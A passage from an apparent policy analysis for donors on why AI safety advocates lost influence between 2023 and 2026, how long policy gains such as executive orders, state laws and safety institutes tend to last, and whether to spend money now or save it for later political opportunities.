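3. People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
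4. They become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer problem replaces it.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals, but programmes created at the peak usually continue.

ChatGPT's release fits the second stage, and the return of official interest after Mythos looks like a revival. Ball expects governments to behave this way and does not mind; Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, quotes him as saying that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". In February 2025 Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* warned altruists not to rely on a revival. Accidents such as Three Mile Island, the nuclear plant accident, revive support for other causes, he wrote, but AI might "go well up until it goes really badly". Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in did revive the issue, though neither was a catastrophe.

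The cycle fits the middle of the story badly. Downs was writing about the public, and the American public did not lose interest. Gallup found that most Americans still wanted safety rules in 2025. Officials did not lose interest either, since Trump, Vance and Newsom all gave AI a great deal of attention while rejecting safety measures.

Downs also described the kind of problem that goes through the cycle, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018). Most people do not suffer from the problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is no longer exciting. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions but does not clearly meet the third, because companies keep releasing models that make news.

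*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether government activity rises and falls as public attention does. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In the five policy areas where activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Governments typically replaced the bodies they had created at the peak. The renamed British and American safety institutes fit this pattern. But Peters and Hogwood counted any replacement as activity, even one that weakened an office, so their figures cannot show whether the later bodies did as much about the problem as the ones they replaced.

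### When movements provoke opponents

In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg concluded that a movement provokes organised opposition when it shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. They also expected such conflicts to last longer where several institutions share power, since a side that loses in one can try another.

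AI politics fits these conditions closely. Andreessen published his first attack a week after the extinction statement, and the number of organisations lobbying on AI rose sharply in 2023. Opponents of regulation found allies among Republicans and some California Democrats. When altruists lost the White House, they turned to state legislatures, and their opponents then asked Congress to override the states. After the Senate refused, Trump tried an executive order and lawsuits.

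A hostile account, From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, dates the reaction later, arguing that altruists had filled a political vacuum and that academics and industry had little reason to lobby before SB 1047. That may be true of many academics, and Wiener, the bill's author, did not expect their opposition. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he said in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. But the lobbying figures show that companies began lobbying at least a year earlier.

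The theory fits the timing better than it fits the two sides. Meyer and Staggenborg were thinking of conflicts like the one over abortion, where both sides have many committed members. Altruists never had a mass following, and their main opponents were companies and investors, who would lobby against a costly rule even if no movement had asked for it. The theory also addresses why opponents organise but not why they won in Sacramento in 2024 and lost in the Senate in 2025.

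If Meyer and Staggenborg are right, altruists could have avoided a backlash only by achieving less, though they might still have made it worse than necessary.

### Did altruists bring it on themselves?

Many altruists and their allies think they made a mistake, but they disagree about what it was. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, blames the movement's habit of talking privately to officials and executives while ignoring the public. It cites a 2024 survey in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named their field's biggest errors. The most common complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

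Leicht agrees that private access stopped working. In 2023, he writes, politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 they had formed opinions, and an aide could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Safety policy was associated with Democrats closely enough for Trump to retaliate against it, but not enough to become part of the Democratic programme. Leicht also thinks Sacks attacked effective altruists more than people worried about jobs because no senators in his party supported the altruists, so attacking them was safe. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation shows how easy the attack was. It called effective altruism a "woke crusade", noted that Moskovitz was one of Biden's biggest donors, and claimed that effective altruists wanted to let China win.

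Yet Leicht opposes the obvious remedy, a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he argues that such a movement would drift toward easier causes and make real public support look manufactured. He attributes the Senate's 99 votes to opposition that politicians believed was genuine, voiced by Senator Blackburn and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. He thinks it will leave out the concerns of altruists who stay out of ordinary politics.

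The day after the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill was too ambitious, "biting off more than it could chew". He suggested separate, smaller measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, and warned altruists against an "unholy alliance" with unions and anti-misinformation campaigners. Alexander replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill, and that large technology companies had ignored the concessions and misdescribed its contents. He borrowed a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and challenged Ball to identify opponents who would accept a slightly weaker version.

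SB 53 partly answered that challenge. It consisted largely of the transparency and whistleblower rules Ball had suggested. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it. But the smaller bill did not end the industry's opposition. Leading the Future launched a month before SB 53 passed, to override state laws like it. SB 53 also drew on a report Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047, so the failed bill may have helped the later one pass.

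The evidence on allies is mixed too. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the coalition that defeated the moratorium, which included unions and child safety groups, as "almost impossibly broad". In February 2025 he had advised altruists to stay away from the backlash in the states, another SB 1047-style fight in California, and alliances against job losses or data centres, calling the likely victories politically poisoned. Altruists who ignored him helped to win frontier laws in three states. He had also seen little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but by that autumn senior Democrats were publishing rival plans. The damage he feared could still come if voters begin to see safety rules as part of a general campaign against technology.

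Critics of executive action say that an order belongs to one party by definition. Some Washington advocates say altruists should have insisted on Republican sponsors for any policy they supported. Biden's order did tie the reporting rule to a civil rights agenda that Republicans wanted to remove. Defenders reply that Congress was not ready to act. It did not pass even the bills to put the US safety institute into law, which both parties and much of the industry supported. If altruists had refused to work on the order in 2023, there would probably have been no federal reporting rule by the end of the year, even on paper.

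These retrospectives deserve some skepticism, because participants tend to exaggerate how much their own side's choices mattered and to recommend the work they already do. Green-Lowe's series *An Activist View of AI Governance* argues that the movement should fund more political advocacy, and its opening post was partly a fundraiser for his advocacy group. He may still be right, but nobody has tested the argument by comparing similar campaigns that used different strategies.

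### Telling the explanations apart

The five proposed causes are hard to separate because there are so few cases to compare. Each cause can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, but there have been perhaps eight important decisions, and they were not independent. Trump's election affected what happened in Paris and London as well as in Washington, and the same companies lobbied in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels. A new president, a Chinese breakthrough and a more confident industry could each help explain almost everything that happened after January 2025.

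The order of events rules out some explanations. DeepSeek came too late to have caused the veto or the revocation, and France changed its mind in 2023, before Trump's return. A change of party explains the revocation almost entirely, since Republicans had promised it. The two California bills are useful to compare because the governor, his party and the main companies were the same both times. The content of the bills evidently mattered, although by the second bill a year had passed and altruists had more allies.

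It may be a mistake to ask how much of the retreat each cause produced. Trump might have signed the stricter draft of the June 2026 order if Sacks and other technology leaders had not called, but a president less friendly to them might have ignored the calls. If both the calls and a friendly president were necessary, there is no correct way to divide the blame between party and industry access.

A Democratic president in 2029 would provide the best test of those two explanations. If party control was the main cause, compulsory reporting should return within months, since the Defense Production Act still allows it. If the industry's money and access mattered more, a Democrat who had taken its donations would leave reporting voluntary.

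## How long political gains last, and which gains of 2023 survived

If a Democratic president brought back mandatory reporting in 2029, American developers would still have trained models for four years without it. So donors need to know how long a gain is likely to last, whatever ends it. Researchers have measured this for other kinds of policy.

### Policies that narrowly won or lost

Funders used to guess how long a new law would matter, often assuming that a successful campaign brought a policy into force about five years early. *Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, tested that assumption using referendums in American states that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass. Comparing all proposals that passed with all that failed would be misleading, because popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to stay in force. But a proposal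 that wins 50.5% of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49.5%, and bad weather could have reversed either result. If the narrow winners and narrow losers were otherwise alike, any later difference between them must come from passing.

The sample covered more than 800 policies put to a vote since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, which had passed at a later attempt. Winning a close vote therefore raised a policy's chance of being in force 100 years later by about 40 percentage points. The gap was 100 points right after the vote, and about two-thirds of the narrowing came from losers passing later, with the rest from winners disappearing. The result hardly varied by subject or political leaning, and smaller samples from Congress and foreign referendums gave similar results.

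Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop thinking about them after the vote, so few try to reverse them. Supporters of a defeated proposal may keep trying. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied local votes on preserving land and found that places where a measure narrowly failed went on to hold about half a referendum more, on average.

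AI policies will probably not last as long. Freitas-Groff found that policies were less persistent on subjects that attracted a lot of attention, and attention to AI has grown since 2023. Congress also tended to pass failed proposals later in a weaker form, as California did when it enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047. A threshold based on training computation may also be out of date in five years, while a rule about land or taxes can still work after fifty.

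### Why executive orders are different

A referendum result stands until voters or legislators organise to change it, but a president can revoke an executive order alone. Thrower (2017) argued in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* that scholars had mostly overlooked how easily later presidents can change these orders.

Presidents issued nearly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and about three quarters have never been revoked. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and the chance is a few points higher if the other party wins the White House. Biden's AI order was at higher risk than most because the Republicans had promised to revoke it, whereas most orders deal with matters that no party platform mentions.

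Some of an order's effects can also outlast it. In 2015 President Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles that the Pentagon had given to police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then soldiers in Michigan had blown up the returned vehicles on a firing range. Presidents have revoked 21% of orders that moved, released or assigned government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. Biden's AI order had a few lasting effects, including published guidance and companies' answers to the January 2024 survey. Its main duty for developers ended once officials were no longer told to demand reports every quarter.

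### Giving somebody a reason to defend a policy

Reforms can fail even after Congress passes them. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed changes to taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation, pollution permits, welfare and government purchasing. He argues that lasting reforms destroy the "policy subsystem", the officials, committees and interest groups that used to run a policy area, and change who has power over that area. When Congress deregulated airlines, for example, it also abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes. Airlines then built their businesses around competition, which left few people able or willing to restore the old system.

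The people who benefit from a policy can also defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their new public health insurance. Altruists can't count on this, because many of the people they want to protect have not been born. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's subject as reforms made for the general public without powerful groups behind them. AI safety rules fit that description well.

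Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build their own support over time, which seems to contradict Patashnik. Patashnik's cases are probably the better guide to AI, because a thousand organisations employ lobbyists to watch AI rules. Those rules can't survive through inattention, as an ordinary ballot measure with no organised enemies can.

*Persistent unilateral action* is more optimistic, using a mathematical model to argue that an executive order can produce lasting change. A weak group may need a sympathetic president to act first. If the order strengthens the group, opposition may soften before the next president takes office. Biden's reporting rule had no time to do this, and it added paperwork for companies without creating a business that anyone would want to protect. The US AI Safety Institute was more useful to industry, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the coalition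 that asked Congress to make it permanent. Illinois's law requiring annual audits may last for a similar reason, because auditors will earn money from it and want to keep it, though they would also have a reason to defend audits that did nothing for safety.

### The arithmetic of repeal

If a policy has the same chance *h* of repeal every year, the chance that it is still in force after *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*, and it lasts 1/*h* years on average.

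| Yearly chance of repeal | Average life | Chance of lasting ten years | Half are gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 11% | about 3 years |
| 2% | 50 years | 82% | about 34 years |

An executive order on a disputed subject is fairly safe until the other party wins the presidency, and then it is likely to be revoked. Suppose the other party has an even chance of winning each election and always revokes the order when it wins. An order signed on the first day of a term would then last at least four years, and eight on average. Biden signed his AI order less than 15 months before his term ended, so on these assumptions it could have expected to last about five years, with an even chance of being revoked within 15 months, as it was. Signing the same order in early 2021 would have given officials time to finish the reporting rule, though few people in the White House would have seen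 the need for such an order before ChatGPT.

Repealing a statute usually takes a majority in two chambers and a signature, so a yearly risk of 2% is more plausible for a statute than for an executive order. But Colorado replaced its AI Act after two years, under pressure from businesses and the Justice Department.

Policies can also come back after repeal, a possibility missing from the simple model. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of repeal each year it is in force and a 10% chance of adoption each year it is not. Over the long run, it will be in force a third of the time. But it could also have been adopted later if the first campaign had failed, so that campaign deserves credit for fewer years. The first victory adds 1/(*h* + *r*) years on average, where *h* is the yearly chance of repeal and *r* is the yearly chance of adoption. That is about 3.3 years here, compared with five if repeal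 were permanent. Revival reduces the difference that the original donors made, though it is good for the public.

The model also treats a law as fully effective until someone repeals it. In practice, officials can stop enforcing it, legislators can cut its fines, or developers can find ways to build dangerous AI systems below its threshold. A year of protection is also worth much less if nobody could have built a dangerous system that year.

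### Where the gains of 2023 stand

A policy can keep its name and legal form after it has stopped serving its purpose, and that purpose can return later under another name, run by people who owe nothing to the altruists. The table therefore gives separate assessments of form, purpose and the altruists' influence, as of December 2026.

| Gain of 2023 | State | Legal form | Original purpose | Altruists' influence over it |
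|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked; parts revived by others | Gone | Partly served by state laws and Trump's voluntary testing | Considerable over the state laws, little over Trump's scheme |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Renamed and kept | Intact | Kept for catastrophic risk, dropped for bias | Some, through researchers; ministers set its task |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed and weakened | Intact, without its own statute | Testing continues, but without public findings | Little beyond some of the staff |
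| July 2023 company commitments | Revived by others | Overtaken by the White House accord of 2026 | Partly served, with more detail on audits | No sign that the White House consulted them |
| Bletchley declaration | Weakened | Never cancelled | Dropped at later summits; Britain wants to revive it | Little |
| Fellows and White House advisers | Mostly lapsed | Posts ended with placements or with Biden's term | Served where people stayed in government | Depends on new placements |
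| Catastrophic risk as a respectable subject | Kept | None needed | Stronger than in 2023 | Shared with many other groups |

Effective altruists had no statute on frontier models in 2023, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois are new gains. But they preserve some of the 2023 executive order that Trump revoked. California's SB 53 requires developers to give the state some of the information that the federal government had sought under that order, and a company that doesn't comply risks a fine.

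The two safety institutes show why legal survival is weak evidence that a political gain has lasted. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in mid-2026 the American institute, CAISI, was still testing frontier models and still had Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. It had about $15 million for the year, while the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

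CAISI also had little say when the government took a much harder line with frontier developers than its voluntary scheme allowed. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which led the company to take them offline, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Altruists in 2023 had wanted a government that could stop a dangerous model, and by 2026 the government had shown that it could at least interrupt one, though with little input from the office they had hoped would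 supply the evidence.

The British institute has more influence than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. These reports may understate CAISI's work, since the administration has told it not to publish. Transformer is not a neutral source, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, but its staffing and funding figures are consistent with CAISI's small budget from Congress.

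The most durable gain was politicians' willingness to discuss losing control of AI, which had no legal form. In 2023 it took an open letter and a statement signed by famous scientists to get them to discuss it. In 2026 the White House accord and the British prime minister's proposed compact both dealt with keeping AI under control. Altruists can no longer decide which policies follow from this concern. A politician who accepts that AI could be catastrophic may conclude that developers need audits, or that the United States must build it first.

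### What altruists did differently

After losing the White House, altruists put more effort into state legislatures. This made sense given the research on persistence, because a state law doesn't end when a new president takes office. State laws also give the altruists' allies in Congress something to bargain with, since companies that must obey state rules have a reason to want a federal law. The risk is that Congress overrides the state laws in return for weak federal duties.

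Advocates also looked for conservative allies. Public First has a Republican arm, and free-market groups joined the letter asking Trump to publish his testing framework. If the main danger to an order is a change of party, support from both parties is the most direct way to reduce the yearly risk of repeal. Bipartisan support also makes a policy less dependent on the altruists, though they have to accept allies who support it for other reasons.

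Public campaigning was the most expensive change, mainly because of Public First's spending on elections. Advertising has little lasting effect on its own. Its value depends on whether the people it helps elect pass laws and whether other legislators stop fearing the industry's money. A membership organisation would last longer, but altruists still have no counterpart to the unions or to the residents' groups fighting data centres.

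Many people in the field also want Congress to put CAISI into statute, so that a commerce secretary could not rename and redirect the office alone, as Lutnick did. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would name the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount.

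In the same session, the committee voted 29 to 0 to make permanent a 2024 pilot scheme that gives academic researchers computing power. Obernolte and Trahan had already tried to protect several such programmes by writing them into law in their larger June draft, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The fight over preemption had stalled that package, so its less controversial parts had a better chance on their own.

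A statute would protect CAISI's existence more than its influence. The committee's bill authorises money, but Congress would still have to provide it each year. Neither companies nor federal agencies would have to follow the office's advice. The bill would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST and giving it more authority. Some lawmakers have discussed placing it in another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote business can conflict with safety. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

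It is hard to tell how much altruists contributed to these bills. Technology companies also want a permanent federal testing office, and members of both parties had sponsored similar bills before Trump took office. If one passes, its broad support will make it durable but will also make it hard for any donor to claim credit.

### Spend now or wait

Altruists had unusual access to governments on AI policy in 2023 and lost most of it in 2025. Governments returned to the subject in 2026, largely without them. Donors could take this as a reason to spend sooner or as a reason to wait.

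One view is that opportunities are brief, so a donor should use each one fully. Officials in 2023 needed detailed proposals within months, and money that arrived in 2025 was too late to shape Biden's order. On this view, altruists should have spent more in 2023, especially on finishing the reporting rule and getting a statute for the safety institute while Biden was president. If AI will soon become too powerful for governments to control, there may not be another chance.

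Opportunities also recur, so money and prepared proposals keep their value. Charlie Bullock of LawAI described AI policy to Transformer as "punctuated equilibria", or long periods of little change interrupted by bursts of legislation. He took the phrase from Caleb Watney, who directs public policy at Coefficient Giving. Bullock said that nothing might happen for a while, but that if "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked", there might suddenly be a lot of interest in strengthening CAISI. The Hugging Face break-in had this kind of effect. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that after it the Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act and to have a committee session on the bill in September. He could act within weeks because Obernolte and Trahan had already written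 the bill.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020), one of the founders of effective altruism, makes a more general case for patience. He defines the "influentialness" of a time as how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. This is close to leverage but covers every way of doing good. He then asks whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If they are not, they should consider investing their money and passing it on. At 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

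His first argument is about probability. If humanity survives, there may be at least a hundred trillion people to come, so before looking at any evidence, any one person's chance of being among the million most influential is at most one in a hundred million. Raising that chance to one in ten would require evidence about ten million times more likely if the person were that influential than if they were not. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. He thinks informal arguments about AI are far too weak, and that people who believe they live at the most important moment in history are probably mistaken.

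His second argument is that people have become better at doing good as they have learned more. An educated European in 1600 did not know that an asteroid strike was possible and could not have prevented one. They would have done more good by leaving money to people today, who may be in the same position relative to their own descendants.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's definition of influence has important ambiguities, and criticises both arguments. MacAskill partly accepts a further, practical objection that a donor only needs to compare the present with times the money can reach. He responds by considering the next thousand years, but a donor to AI policy may be choosing among the next ten. In that case, the starting chance that this year is the best one is one in ten, and evidence that is three times as likely if this year is the best one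 as if it isn't raises the chance to one in four. A new Congress or a serious accident could provide such evidence. MacAskill's argument should make people doubt that 2026 is the most important year in history, but it doesn't show whether a donor should spend in 2026 or 2029.

### Trammell's patient donors

The economist Philip Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) studies donors who differ in patience. In its simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient donors spend nothing later. Impatient donors have an advantage because they move first, knowing that patient donors will pay for whatever remains. A patient altruist might therefore leave today's election campaigns to Anthropic and other donors and save for needs that nobody else will meet. This works only if today's donors are funding what the altruist wants. Anthropic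 can pay for advertisements about transparency, but it is unlikely to fund a campaign for a power to block its own models.

In their introduction to the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) asked whether COVID-19 was the kind of crisis patient donors should save for. Trammell thought not, because most of its harm would come within a few years, so governments and impatient donors would readily pay to deal with it. He thought patient donors should wait until they are richer or until a crisis has unusually long-lasting effects. Human extinction would be permanent, so a patient donor who believed that AI might cause it soon would have a strong reason to spend now. Disagreement about AI spending is therefore often about when the danger will come, and only partly about patience.

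Waiting has other risks. A war could wipe out the money, a government could seize it, or later trustees could abandon the founder's aims. Trustees could also keep following those aims long after most people had come to think them wrong. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, gives the example of giving $10 billion to poor people, who could invest it in the same kind of fund that a patient foundation would use. If they would rather spend it, it is fair to ask why a foundation should wait on their behalf. This objection is weaker for AI risk, because future generations can't receive the money now and choose for themselves.

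*Patient vs urgent longtermism*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that spending on research, training and spreading ideas can also be an investment, because it may later bring the cause more people and money. The author thought longtermism had grown much faster than the stock market over the previous twenty years. One reader considered the objection that such growth must eventually slow, so starting sooner might only bring forward a limited period of fast growth. The reader concluded that this mostly fails for longtermism, because the people it recruits would keep investing for the cause after the fast growth ended. Freitas-Groff's results support treating at least some policy campaigns as investments too, because a law passed today can keep working for decades without further spending. But the events of 2023 to 2025 showed a drawback that the post did not address, since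 a movement's visible success can also bring more money to its opponents.

### How much better must the next window be?

The table shows how much more a dollar must achieve at the next political opportunity than it would today for saving it to break even. It assumes that saved money earns 5% a year and that the donor spends all of it when the opportunity comes. The calculation also allows for a yearly chance that the money comes too late to help, because of a catastrophe, because AI has escaped political control, or because the fund has lost its purpose.

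| Chance each year that it becomes too late | One-in-three chance of a window each year | One-in-twenty chance of a window each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 times as much | 1.05 times as much |
| 20% | 1.6 times as much | 4.8 times as much |

When the yearly risk is 5%, interest almost offsets it, so how long the donor waits hardly matters. At 20%, how often windows open matters a great deal. Many altruists who work on AI think the most dangerous period may come within a few years, which puts them closer to the bottom row. Saving makes sense for them only if they expect another window soon, or a much better one later.

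Government attention surged in 2023 and again in 2026, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often such opportunities arise. Altruists also had much less access the second time. A donor who saved money in 2023 could have spent it in 2026, but it would not have got them into the meetings where Trump's advisers shortened the testing period.

Prepared proposals are cheaper to maintain than large reserves, and officials can use them even if they don't invite the people who wrote them. But the proposals need updating. A 2023 bill that relied on training computation, for example, would have needed changes after OpenAI's o1 model made that a less reliable measure. A donor can pay a few lawyers and engineers to keep such drafts current for a small fraction of the $13 million or more that Public First spent on one New York primary.
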